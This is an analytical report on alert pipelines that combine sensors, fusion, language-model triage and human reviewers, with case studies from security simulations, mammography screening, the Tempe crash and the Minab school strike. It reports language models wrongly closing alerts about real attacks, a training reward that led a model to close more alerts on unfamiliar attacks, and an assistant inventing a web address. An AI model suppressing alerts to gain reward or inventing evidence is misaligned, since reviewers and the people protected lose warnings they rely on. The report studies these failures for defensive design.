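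A generative model could relieve the overworked reviewer. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05, a model with the closing rates used earlier would reduce 509 alerts to 58, and the day's harm would be about 320. That is less than the 370 the reviewer can achieve alone when short of time, but more than the 290 the reviewer can achieve alone with enough time. Sorkin and Woods's analysis covers an alarm and a person, so extending it to a generative model assumes that the model's closing rates don't change with the threshold.

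### When more alarms cause more misses

The third column of the table shows a feedback loop. Suppose the plant starts with a false-alarm rate of 0.01. The sensor gives 107 alerts a day, the reviewer checks them all, and the plant acts on 6.5 threats. After a serious miss, the plant's manager lowers the threshold. The sensor now flags 9.0 threats a day instead of 7.3, but it gives 509 alerts, so the reviewer can check fewer than a third of them and the plant acts on only 2.5 threats. If the manager blames the sensor for the new misses and lowers the threshold again, raising the false-alarm rate to 0.20, the plant acts on only 0.7 threats a day.

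Loss of trust can start the same loop before the reviewer runs out of time. The plant acts on fewer threats whenever the reviewer's compliance falls by a larger proportion than the sensor's hit rate rises. Moving from a false-alarm rate of 0.05 to 0.20 raises the hit rate from 0.90 to 0.98, but it also raises daily alerts from about 500 to 2,000. If the reviewer had been accepting 90 per cent of real alerts, a fall to below about 82 per cent would cancel the gain, and that fall is small compared with the increase in alerts.

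The loop is deduced from separate findings. Dixon, Wiczorek and their colleagues found that false alarms reduce compliance, but they fixed the aids' settings in advance, so their experiments had no manager who could respond to misses by lowering the threshold.

The loop doesn't always occur. If the reviewer has time for every alert and keeps checking them equally well, lowering the threshold works as the manager intended, and the number of threats the plant acts on rises from 8.1 to 8.8. The loop also doesn't occur if the scores are sound and the reviewer always takes the 160 highest-scoring alerts first, because the extra alarms go to the bottom of the queue. People who can observe the situation themselves are less affected, like the air traffic controllers who were already following the aircraft when an alert sounded. And if most alerts are already real, as in Wickens and Colcombe's experiments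 with pilots, a few more false ones may do little damage.

The manager can also stop the loop by finding out which stage missed each threat. A lower threshold might have helped if the sensor never flagged the threat, but it would only have added to the queue if the model closed the alert or the reviewer never reached it.

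## What tests of whole pipelines have measured

To find out which stage missed a threat, testers have to know which events were threats and follow each one from the sensors to the final decision. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, a single-author preprint (Canale, November 2026), did this for a simulated company whose security monitoring combines detectors, a fusion stage and a language model. Its strength is that it counts the attacks lost at each stage, whereas most tests score one stage on the inputs it receives.

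### Attacks found within ten false alarms a day

Canale modelled the company on Google's public descriptions of its systems. The simulated company has 200 employees, 343 devices and 35 kinds of log, which record about 415,000 events a day. The simulator adds 26 types of attack, along with harmless activity that resembles them, such as nightly backups or an engineer using emergency access during a real breakdown. Because the simulator generates every event, the record of which ones belong to an attack is exact.

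Canale ranks a pipeline's alerts from highest score to lowest and measures recall as the share of attacks found before false alarms exceed ten a day. The limit represents the analysts' time, and it changes which detectors score well. A set of 29 known attack patterns, matched against one event at a time, found 73 per cent of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day, and it found none within the limit of ten.

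The fusion stage keeps a running risk, r, for each person, device or service. Each new signal has a weight, w, between 0 and 1, and updates the risk as follows:

new risk = 1 − (1 − r) × (1 − w)

Two signals with a weight of 0.5 therefore produce a risk of 0.75. The formula treats signals as independent, so a rule that fires all day could push a harmless laptop's risk close to 1. To prevent this, Canale divides each signal's score by 1 + f ÷ 10, where f is the number of times its rule fires per day. If a rule fires 90 times a day, its signals' scores are divided by 10. False alarms fell from 290 a day with a much milder discount to 30 a day with this one. Overall recall was no lower, and recall within the budget rose from 0.10 to 0.49.

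The next improvement came from linking evidence across systems. If a person owns a laptop that obtained a login for a production machine, a signal about any one of these also adds 40 per cent of its weight to those directly linked to it. Canale compared fusion with and without these links, using the same attacks, signals and budget. On 121 attacks that left traces in several layers of the company's systems, the links raised recall from 0.62 to 0.81. On 238 attacks confined to one layer, recall rose only from 0.63 to 0.66. This is good evidence that the links caused the gain, because there was little for them to connect in single-layer attacks.

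Linking depends on accurate records of who owns what. Without the device inventory, the pipeline treated a person and their laptop as two unrelated entities, each with half the evidence, and false alarms rose by 64 per cent. The plant would have the same problem because it has two names for one stretch of fence.

Canale also made the budget easier to meet than it would be in practice by choosing the cut-off using the correct answers. When Canale fixed the cut-off on three simulated worlds and applied it to seven others, linked fusion kept its overall recall of 0.71 but exceeded ten false alarms a day in three of the seven. Growth in population and traffic was a more serious problem. With ten times as many people and ten times as much traffic, one fusion design's recall within the budget fell from 0.62 to 0.32, because there was ten times as much harmless activity that could set off false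 alarms.

Real security teams also report gains from fusion. In risk-based alerting, a method first proposed in 2018, software adds up the risk from related alerts and shows analysts only the riskiest combinations. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) collects reports from teams that use it. In one team, the share of alerts that were real rose from about 7 to 33 per cent, and another team cut its alerts by 80 per cent. The teams measured these results themselves, and neither figure measures how many real attacks stopped producing an alert. In Canale's simulation, adding up risks found only 2 per cent of attacks within the budget, though a real team would probably tune its scores.

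### A third of the attacks lost without an invented event

Canale then had a language model triage the alerts from the simpler, unlinked fusion stage. The 36 scored hours contained 73 attacks, of which the fusion stage had detected 39. For each alert, the model received up to 25 events and some context, such as the person's job and usual working hours. It returned a verdict, a confidence and the identifiers of the events it had relied on. A verdict of "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.7 closed the alert.

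| Triage | False alarms per day | Share of alerts that are real | Detected attacks left with no alert | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 57% | – | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 88% | 17 of 39 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 88% | 12 of 39 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 4 with search tools | 9.3 | 75% | 9 of 39 | 0.41 |

Without search tools, both models removed about 90 per cent of the false alarms, but they also removed 12 to 17 of the detected attacks. Nearly nine in ten of the remaining alerts were real, so the queue would have looked much better to an analyst.

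These losses were alerts that the models wrongly closed. No answer cited an event that was absent from the evidence, and when the alert concerned a real attack, 56 to 68 per cent of the cited events belonged to that attack. The models were given the right events and still judged them harmless. A program that compared citations with the log, much as the checks in the financial pipeline compared figures with reference values, would have passed every answer. However, Canale's check covered only event identifiers, so the models' short summaries may have contained unsupported claims.

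Whether such a model is worth using depends on how common attacks are. Gemini 4 removed about 44 false alarms during the test and lost 12 attacks, so it removed fewer than four false alarms for each attack it lost. That is a bad trade for a security team. But the simulated company suffers about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real company of 200 people would. If attacks were a hundred times rarer and the model closed the same shares of real and false alarms, it would remove about 370 false alarms for each attack it lost, though it would still lose 31 per cent of the attacks that the fusion stage had detected.

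### Better evidence for the same model

The largest improvement came from changing the fusion stage that feeds the model. In the same world of 73 attacks, the pipeline with Gemini 4 kept 27 attacks (a recall of 0.37) with the simpler fusion stage and 49 (0.67) with a linked stage that had better-tuned rules. Both versions produced 3.3 false alarms a day. The better fusion stage detected 49 attacks instead of 39, which accounts for 10 of the 22 extra attacks. The other 12 are attacks that the model no longer erased.

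Linked fusion helps prevent missed attacks when the model wrongly closes an alert, because it usually raises several alerts about each attack, on the person, the laptop and the service involved. In three simulated worlds, Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained attack events, but every attack kept at least one other alert. Linked fusion also creates more reading, opening 4.3 case files for each detected attack, compared with 2.2 without links.

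The comparison between 0.37 and 0.67 does not completely isolate the effect of fusion, because Canale gives the same 0.67 for the complete pipeline, which also has fixed rules on what the model may close. A separate test without those rules still supports the conclusion. Over three worlds, linked fusion detected 0.607 of the attacks, and 0.587 remained after Gemini 4 had triaged every alert.

### Limiting what the model may close

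In the complete pipeline, rare and severe signals go straight to an analyst, as does any alert with a risk of 0.9 or more. The model triages the rest, but can close an alert only if its stated confidence is at least 0.9.

The first three worlds contained 209 attacks, of which the detectors and fusion stage found 127. Of these, 102 would reach an analyst regardless of the model's output, and only 25 depended on it. Gemini 4 erased none of the 25 and reduced false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. Twenty-five cases are too few to show that the pipeline is safe, since a model that erased one attack in ten would still have about a 7 per cent chance of erasing none. After fixing the design, Canale generated three new worlds, in which the model erased four attacks. Recall fell from 0.59 without the model to 0.57 with it, while false alarms fell from 20 to 5.8 a day.

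A rule based on the model's stated confidence works only if that confidence varies. Canale also tried small models trained on labelled alerts. They stated a confidence of 0.9 on every answer because every training example contained that number, so the rule never stopped them. One of these models erased 15 of the 25 attacks. Another, trained for twice as long on a narrower set of attack types, erased none but left 10.2 false alarms a day.

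The reward used in training may also encourage models to close alerts. In one experiment, a small model earned 1 point for closing a false alarm and lost 1 for closing an attack. Sending an alert for review earned 0.5 points if it was an attack and nothing otherwise. If an alert has a probability p of being an attack, closing it earns 1 − 2p on average and reviewing it earns 0.5p, so closing earns more whenever p is below 0.4. In all six training runs, including two with a larger penalty for closing attacks, the model closed 43 to 86 per cent of alerts about unfamiliar types of attack, up from 36 per cent before training. Canale offers the reward only as a possible explanation, because the larger penalty had mixed results.

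The plant could instead base its rules on the condition of the evidence. For example, it could bar the model from closing any alert with a failed permit query or an unpowered sensor, regardless of the model's confidence. Canale did not test such a rule.

### Unfamiliar attacks, real logs and missing people

The complete pipeline detected 113 of 128 attacks (88 per cent) of the types its rules were tuned on, but only 14 of 81 (17 per cent) of the types held out from tuning. The language model made no difference to either figure, because the earlier stages had already missed the other attacks. The overall recall of 0.61 therefore depends heavily on the proportion of attacks that are of types the rules were tuned on.

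The detectors and fusion stages nearly failed on real logs. Canale ran them on 58 days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where a team of authorised testers had staged attacks. Even with 100 false alarms a day allowed, only one alert caught the testers' activity, and it covered 19 of 169 attack cases. These records came from one source and had no tables linking people to devices, so fusion had little to combine. In the simulated company, every system was logged and every link was available.

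No analysts took part in the study. The budget represents how many false alarms they can tolerate, but not whether they recognise a real attack or believe a wrong verdict. It also leaves out most of what they would have to read. With Gemini 4, the complete pipeline would send analysts about 124 alerts a day, grouped into 91 case files, and only about 5 of those files would contain no attack. A real analyst's queue usually contains few attacks, and people miss more threats when threats are rare.

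*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) calculates the effect of adding a human reviewer. Its automated layers detect 98.4 per cent of attacks and have a false-alarm rate of 14.3 per cent. Adding an analyst who recognises 90 per cent of attacks and checks every alert reduces the false-alarm rate to 0.7 per cent, but also reduces detection to 88.5 per cent. The calculation keeps the analyst's accuracy constant however long the queue of alerts is, though experiments on people give little reason to expect this.

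### Six analysts and 108 tickets

Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, studied analysts in a university's security operations centre. Two of the researchers worked there as analysts for about 14 months and built an assistant from a language model. The assistant reads an alert ticket, searches the centre's logs and outside databases, and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. It cannot close a ticket or change any system.

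Six experienced analysts used the assistant on 108 real tickets between April and July 2026. They reused at least part of its draft in 91 per cent of their final reports, but kept its verdict in only 67 per cent and its recommended action in 69 per cent. Because the analysts sometimes reused the text without accepting its conclusions, measuring reuse alone would have overstated how far they deferred to the assistant.

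Some disagreements arose because the assistant lacked knowledge that the analysts had. It judged 40 tickets uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 involved the same kind of private network tunnel, which looks suspicious in isolation but is ordinary at a university where students run their own devices. The assistant had no tool to look up how common these tunnels were, which the analysts already knew.

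When the analysts changed a verdict, they usually lowered it. They lowered 8 of the assistant's 30 "malicious" verdicts and raised 2 of its 40 "uncertain" ones. The counts imply that they accepted all 38 of its "benign" verdicts. Those verdicts may all have been right, but any real attack among them would have been wrongly closed, and the study had no independent record of which alerts were real attacks.

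On 26 tickets, the analyst deleted the assistant's statement of uncertainty before filing the report, so people can drop qualifiers just as models do. Local knowledge probably justified many of these deletions, but anyone who reads these tickets later will find a firm conclusion and no sign that the evidence was ambiguous.

In one ticket, the assistant invented a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. An analyst caught the error by asking where the address had come from. Banstola and colleagues take this as evidence that the analysts remained vigilant. One caught error is encouraging, but it cannot establish how often analysts would catch such errors.

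Analysts seem to have used the assistant much more once its evidence was easy to check. For the first four weeks, the assistant reported its search results as text, and analysts used it on only three tickets. The researchers then added automatic screenshots of the pages it had searched. Analysts used it on 105 tickets after that, and by the final week it handled about 65 per cent of the centre's tickets. Because the model did not generate the screenshots, analysts could use them to check whether its text about the search results was true. There was no comparison group, so other changes and growing familiarity may also have increased use.

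The estimated time savings of 30 to 50 per cent are less certain, because analysts estimated their usual times from memory and chose which tickets to give the assistant. One analyst's median time with the assistant was 7.6 minutes, compared with an estimated 15 minutes without it. Another analyst's median was 20.6 minutes, compared with estimates of 8 minutes for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one.

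*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, describes a larger field study in which 45 analysts at one organisation sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months. The most common uses were understanding computer commands (31 per cent) and writing or editing text (22 per cent). The analysts consulted the model when they wanted help, so the study provides little evidence about what happens when a model decides which alerts analysts see.

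### Mammograms with one reader or two

The best evidence from real reviewers comes from breast screening in Sweden, where the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading mammograms. In the ordinary method, two radiologists read every examination. In the other, an AI system scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read each examination, and a second read only those that scored 10. The AI system was an image classifier, so the trial provides no evidence about generated text.

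*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, reports that the AI-supported method found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under ordinary reading, and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent. That is about 1.12 readings per examination instead of 2, so roughly one examination in eight still had two readers.

Researchers also followed the women for up to two years to count interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening and the next one. Pipelines rarely have such a record of the cases they miss. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The top of that range is below 1.20, the largest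 ratio the trial had set as acceptable, so the AI-supported method met its safety target. The results do not establish that it reduced interval cancers.

Recall, which medicine calls sensitivity, rose from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent, and the false-alarm rate was about 1.5 per cent with either method. Recall rose mainly because screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the other group. The AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Since random assignment should have given both groups a similar number of cancers, most of the extra ones would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may save lives, or lead to treatment that some women never needed. According to the position paper, a benefit is more likely, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive but had not spread to the lymph nodes.

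The AI system and the radiologists also seem to miss different cancers. In a retrospective Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the version of the system used in MASAI gave its highest score to 45 per cent of interval cancers, on examinations that radiologists had passed as clear. It gave a lower score to about 13 per cent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, so closing every examination with a lower score would have missed some of them.

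MASAI avoided that risk because the system could not close a case by itself. At least one radiologist read every examination, and the score only determined whether a second one did. This limit is much stricter than Canale's rules. A plant that copied MASAI's approach would have a reviewer check all 509 alerts and use the model to choose which ones needed a second reviewer.

MASAI's good results contrast with those of the earlier mammography experiment, but the suggestions in that experiment were often deliberately wrong, while MASAI measured the outcome of ordinary use. Some radiologists in MASAI may still have followed wrong scores or marks, but any resulting errors did not outweigh the benefits. The AI group received both the triage and the marks, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

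| Study | Sensor fusion | Generative model | Human reviewers | Counted missed threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canale | Yes, mainly simulated logs | Yes | No, only an alert budget | Yes |
| *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* | Yes, in working security teams | No | Present, but not tested separately | No |
| Banstola and colleagues | Not tested | Yes | Six analysts | No |
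| Gommers and colleagues (MASAI) | No | No, an image classifier | Radiologists | Yes, for up to two years |

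## How errors travelled through deployed systems

Canale could follow every simulated attack because the simulator recorded the correct answers. When a deployed system fails, investigators have to reconstruct the chain of errors from logs, interviews and whatever the organisations involved release. The record is fullest for a fatal car crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, thinner for a gun alert at a Maryland school in 2025, and thinnest for a missile strike on an Iranian school in 2026. In each case, people were supposed to catch the errors of an automated stage. None of the accounts shows a generative model affecting the outcome, so this evidence covers only detection, sensor fusion and human review.

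### Lost tracks in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Uber's software was driving, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data and video of the operator to reconstruct the last ten seconds before the crash almost moment by moment in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

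The software combined lidar, radar and camera data to label each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". Most labels came with a likely goal. For example, a bicycle in a traffic lane would probably keep moving along the lane. The software then predicted the object's path from this goal and the object's earlier positions. But whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. A single position gives no speed or direction, so after most label changes the software treated the woman as stationary.

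| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
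| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system reported no sensor failure and tracked the woman until the crash. Mistaking a person pushing a bicycle for a bicycle is an ordinary classification error. The design made that error worse because each time the system relabelled the object, it discarded the evidence that the object was moving steadily across the road.

The software also did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could have predicted the woman's crossing from her speed, but only if it had consistently labelled her as a pedestrian, and it never labelled her as one. Uber knew that people crossed away from crosswalks, since it trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them.

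### Braking withheld to avoid false alarms

Uber's software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, avoiding the woman would have required braking harder than Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared. In such emergencies, the software delayed braking for one second to check the hazard and give the operator time to act. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator received no signal that the delay had begun. When it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown, because it used maximum braking only when it could still prevent a crash.

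Removing the delay alone would probably have made little difference. Uber also limited how quickly braking could increase, to 5 metres per second squared each second. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that a car braking immediately within both limits would still have hit the woman at about 35 mph (56 km/h), compared with the actual 39 mph (63 km/h). With the faster increase that Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph (37 km/h). To stop in time within its original limits, the car would have had to predict her path earlier.

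The operator was the only other safeguard. She began looking down towards the bottom of the centre console 6 seconds before impact, just before the radar first detected the woman, and looked up about 1 second before impact. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she had spent 34 per cent of the driving time looking down. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and begin responding in time to prevent the crash.

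The NTSB calls the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the poor monitoring of a system that rarely fails. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, which fits that explanation. But she also deliberately broke company rules by streaming a programme at work, and the investigation cannot establish how much of her distraction came from trusting the car and how much from wanting to watch the show.

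Uber had removed other checks for reasons that each made sense on their own. It switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking during automated driving because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between competing commands. About five months before the crash, it replaced its two-person crews with single operators. A new tablet had simplified the second person's note-taking, and the change let Uber run more cars.

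Supervisors could have monitored operators through cameras inside the cars, but they rarely watched the video. In the few checks they made between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators breaking the phone policy. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. By the month before the crash, Uber had evidence that its human safeguard was unreliable, but it still depended on one operator per car.

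### A cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

The Maryland case began with a camera alert that human reviewers handled correctly. Baltimore County's schools use gun-detection software from Omnilert. The Baltimore Banner reports that when the software detects a possible gun, trained safety staff look at the image and either validate the alert, which means notifying the police, or cancel it. Staff in the school building also receive the alerts, but only to keep them informed.

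Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives a timeline of an alert at Kenwood High School one evening in October 2025. The software issued the alert at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, two school safety managers and a safety official from the county police department had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17, the school's principal reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23.

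The officers were responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. The false alarm began as an unchecked detection by software, became a cancelled alert, and then reached the police as a report from a school, which they had much more reason to believe. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that officers pointed guns at Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, who recalled about eight police cars.

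Maryland's inspector general for education concluded that the perceived threat was the student's hand movement, not the bag of crisps that most accounts say the software mistook for a gun, according to The Baltimore Banner. The inspector general found no sign of bias in the system. Training the detector on more pictures of crisp packets would therefore not prevent errors caused by hand movements.

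The timeline is not independent, because it comes from the school system, whose own staff passed on the alert. It still shows fairly clearly where the failure occurred. Building staff receive cancellations as well as alerts, but whether the principal missed the cancellation or discounted it, nothing in the procedure stopped a cancelled alert from being passed on, so more accurate reviewers would not have helped.

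The school system planned to remind staff of the procedure during annual safety training. Reminders are a weak remedy, judging by the "Verify" labels in Skitka's experiment. The schools could instead send alerts to building staff only after the review. That would have prevented the police response at Kenwood, but it would also delay a real warning by a minute or two.

### A clarinet and an unseen gun

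In December 2025, a middle school in Florida went into lockdown after ZeroEyes software mistook a student's clarinet for a gun and the company's human analysts passed the alert on, according to news reports. More accurate reviewers could have stopped the error, although an analyst who can't rule out a gun in a school has good reason to pass the alert on.

Omnilert's software at Antioch High School in Nashville did not detect the gun used in a shooting there on 22 January 2025, when a 17-year-old killed one student and wounded another before killing himself. Officials said that no camera had a clear enough view of the gun for the software to detect it. The software sent no alert, so reviewers had nothing to judge.

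Campus Alert Archive, an unsigned website, says the shooter fired ten rounds in about 17 seconds. If that is right, an alert triggered by the first shot would have come too late to stop the shooting even without human review, though it could have brought help sooner. To prevent such an attack, the software has to detect the gun before the shooting starts, so the gun must be visible to a camera early enough. None of the three school systems is known to have used a generative model.

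### From a 2019 note to a strike on a school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The main account of how the school became a target, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (September 2026), relies largely on unnamed officials involved in a still-unpublished Pentagon investigation.

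The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and the US military still classified the site as a Guard facility. The fusion stage was Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines more than 150 data inputs to help commanders select and coordinate targets. Human reviewers worked before and after this stage.

| Link in the chain | What reportedly happened | Basis for the claim |
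|---|---|---|
| The site changed | Walls and entrances separated the school from the base by 2017 | Commercial satellite images |
| An analyst noticed | The analyst logged remarks in 2019 in a system not connected to the main target database | Unnamed officials |
| The record stayed the same | Later reviews did not lead anyone to correct the classification | Press accounts of the investigation |
| Maven processed the site | The site went in as a Guard facility and came out as a recommended first-day target | People involved in the investigation |
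| Final review | Reviewers kept the classification, and no civilian-harm specialist looked at the site | Officials involved in the investigation |

Outsiders can check only the physical changes to the site. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The evidence for the links inside the military comes from what officials told reporters, and those officials said they could share only limited information.

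Several outlets have published the same findings. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* credits them to an investigation by Bloomberg News, as do other outlets, so the repeated coverage adds less confirmation than it seems to. Counting each article as a separate source would be the same mistake as a fusion stage counting one camera alert three times.

### Why nobody corrected the record

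Old software is part of the explanation. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the main target database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. An automated replacement is years behind schedule, although federal auditors at the US Government Accountability Office pointed out deficiencies in 2020.

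Old imagery is another part of the explanation, but the published details are not fully consistent. The New York Times reported that targeting staff used satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. But commercial images from early 2019, seven years before the strike, already showed the walls and the playground. The military's image may have been a little older than reported, or less clear. The school may also have been visible but not recognised, in which case newer images alone would not have prevented the error.

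Reviewers also had little time. The US struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven condensed into several minutes much of the work of preparing lists of proposed targets, which had taken staff hours in past conflicts. The Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm teams by roughly 90 per cent, and the team at Central Command, which carried out the strike, had gone from ten people to one. If that person had spent ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets, the work would have taken about 167 hours, compared with about 17 hours each for a team of ten.

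A civilian-harm review was not mandatory, and it is uncertain whether one would have raised doubts about the site. Target vetting, the military's procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, is also optional. The Decoder reports that a former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether anyone requested it for Minab.

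### Maven, its users and its data

Officials told the Los Angeles Times that some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Nobody has explained why they expected this. If the officials are right, staff took the absence of a warning as evidence that the record was sound. With alarms, this is called excessive reliance, and it is especially dangerous when the system was never designed to give the warning.

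A Palantir spokesperson told the paper that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with the company's contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but added that users of such tools often develop expectations that differ from the contract. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies.

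The denial and the reported over-reliance can both be true. Software can do everything its contract requires while its users rely on it for a check that the contract makes their responsibility. The new functions suggest that such a check was technically possible, but they don't show that Palantir was obliged to provide it earlier.

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, argues most strongly that human-maintained data caused the error. Former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign told him that the compound had probably been on a target list built over many years. Analysts had missed changes in satellite images, or failed to add publicly available information about the school to the database. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Albergotti argues that AI would be unlikely to make such an error, because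 it can take in far more information than the present system.

Albergotti is persuasive about where the error began, but less so about what AI would have done, because that depends on the evidence it received. Software with access to recent images and business listings might have found the school, but so might a person with the same material and enough time. If the software had received only the target database, it would have repeated the classification. Albergotti wrote in March, six months before officials described the over-reliance on Maven, so his account covers the source of the error more than the failure to catch it.

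Maven's detection software has also been linked to an error that began with a correct detection. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an American raid near the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, who said they had been on their way home from work at an olive press. The military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, the software detected the vehicle correctly, and the error was in treating it as a threat.

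### Did a generative model help choose the school?

Maven includes a generative model, Anthropic's Claude. Albergotti reports that Claude scans and summarises documents for the system, and The Decoder says it also suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war.

That figure, even combined with the 1,000 or more targets the US struck in the first 24 hours, does not show that Claude suggested the school. The two groups of targets may overlap only partly, and the military had classified the site as a target years before it used language models. None of the published accounts connects Claude's output to Minab. A generative model could still have summarised the site's file or affected its rank on the list, but only the military's records could show whether it did.

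Those records may stay secret for some time. The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March 2026 under a general from outside Central Command, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). The officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times said the investigation had been nearly complete for several months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that senior officials intended to withhold the report until at least after the congressional elections. There was no news of its release by mid-November.

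A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of its completion. The Pentagon says the investigation is still under way, so the 30 days would not yet have started. The United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran found that the US had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime.

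### Where each chain could have been broken

Tempe is the only case in which anyone has tested possible remedies. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements and found that its factory-fitted braking would have avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed and allowed for jaywalkers. This version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

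Both companies were testing their own products, and Volvo's simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. An outside test supports Volvo's result. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash with a dummy on a closed course, and a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

The remedies may cause more false alarms, which were Uber's reason for withholding braking. Uber reported no increase after it removed the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h) on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. It is unknown whether the result would hold at the 45 mph (72 km/h) Uber had allowed in Tempe.

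The other chains have likely breaking points, but nobody has tested them.

| Case | Most direct place to stop the error | What might still have gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Keep the pedestrian's track when her label changes | More false alarms at higher speeds |
| Kenwood | Make a cancellation stop every copy of the alert | Staff could still call the police on their own judgement |
| Florida | Give analysts more images before they decide | A slower response to a real gun |
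| Antioch | Place cameras where a gun would be visible earlier | The attacker could keep the gun hidden |
| Minab | Connect the analyst's note to the target record | Reviewers could overlook the note or discount it |

In Tempe, at Kenwood and at Minab, a person or system in the organisation had the information needed to correct the error. The car had recorded the woman's earlier positions, safety staff had cancelled the alert, and an analyst had written down that the site had changed. None of this information affected the next decision. The stages that held it were already right, so making them more accurate would not have helped, but a better hand-off might have.

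This pattern may partly reflect hindsight, since warnings are easier to find once the outcome is known. Analysts log remarks about many sites, and most presumably concern changes that don't matter. Connecting all of them to the target database would have given reviewers more to read when they already had too little time. Checking targets against public maps, as some targeting experts suggested to reporters, would have the same problem, because many real military sites have schools or housing nearby.

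The Minab note would have been most useful as a condition on approving the target. For instance, the database could have barred planners from approving any site with an unresolved remark about a change of use. That would have forced someone to look at a recent image of the school, but it would also have delayed strikes on legitimate targets with similar remarks. The number of such targets is not public.

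### One crash in about 50,000 trips

These cases don't show how often such failures occur. The closest available figure to a rate is from Tempe, where Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash. If the route had been chosen in advance, one fatal crash in 50,000 trips would be consistent with a true rate between about 1 in 9,000 and 1 in 2 million. But it was chosen only because the crash happened there, so the calculation exaggerates the risk of Uber's routes in general.

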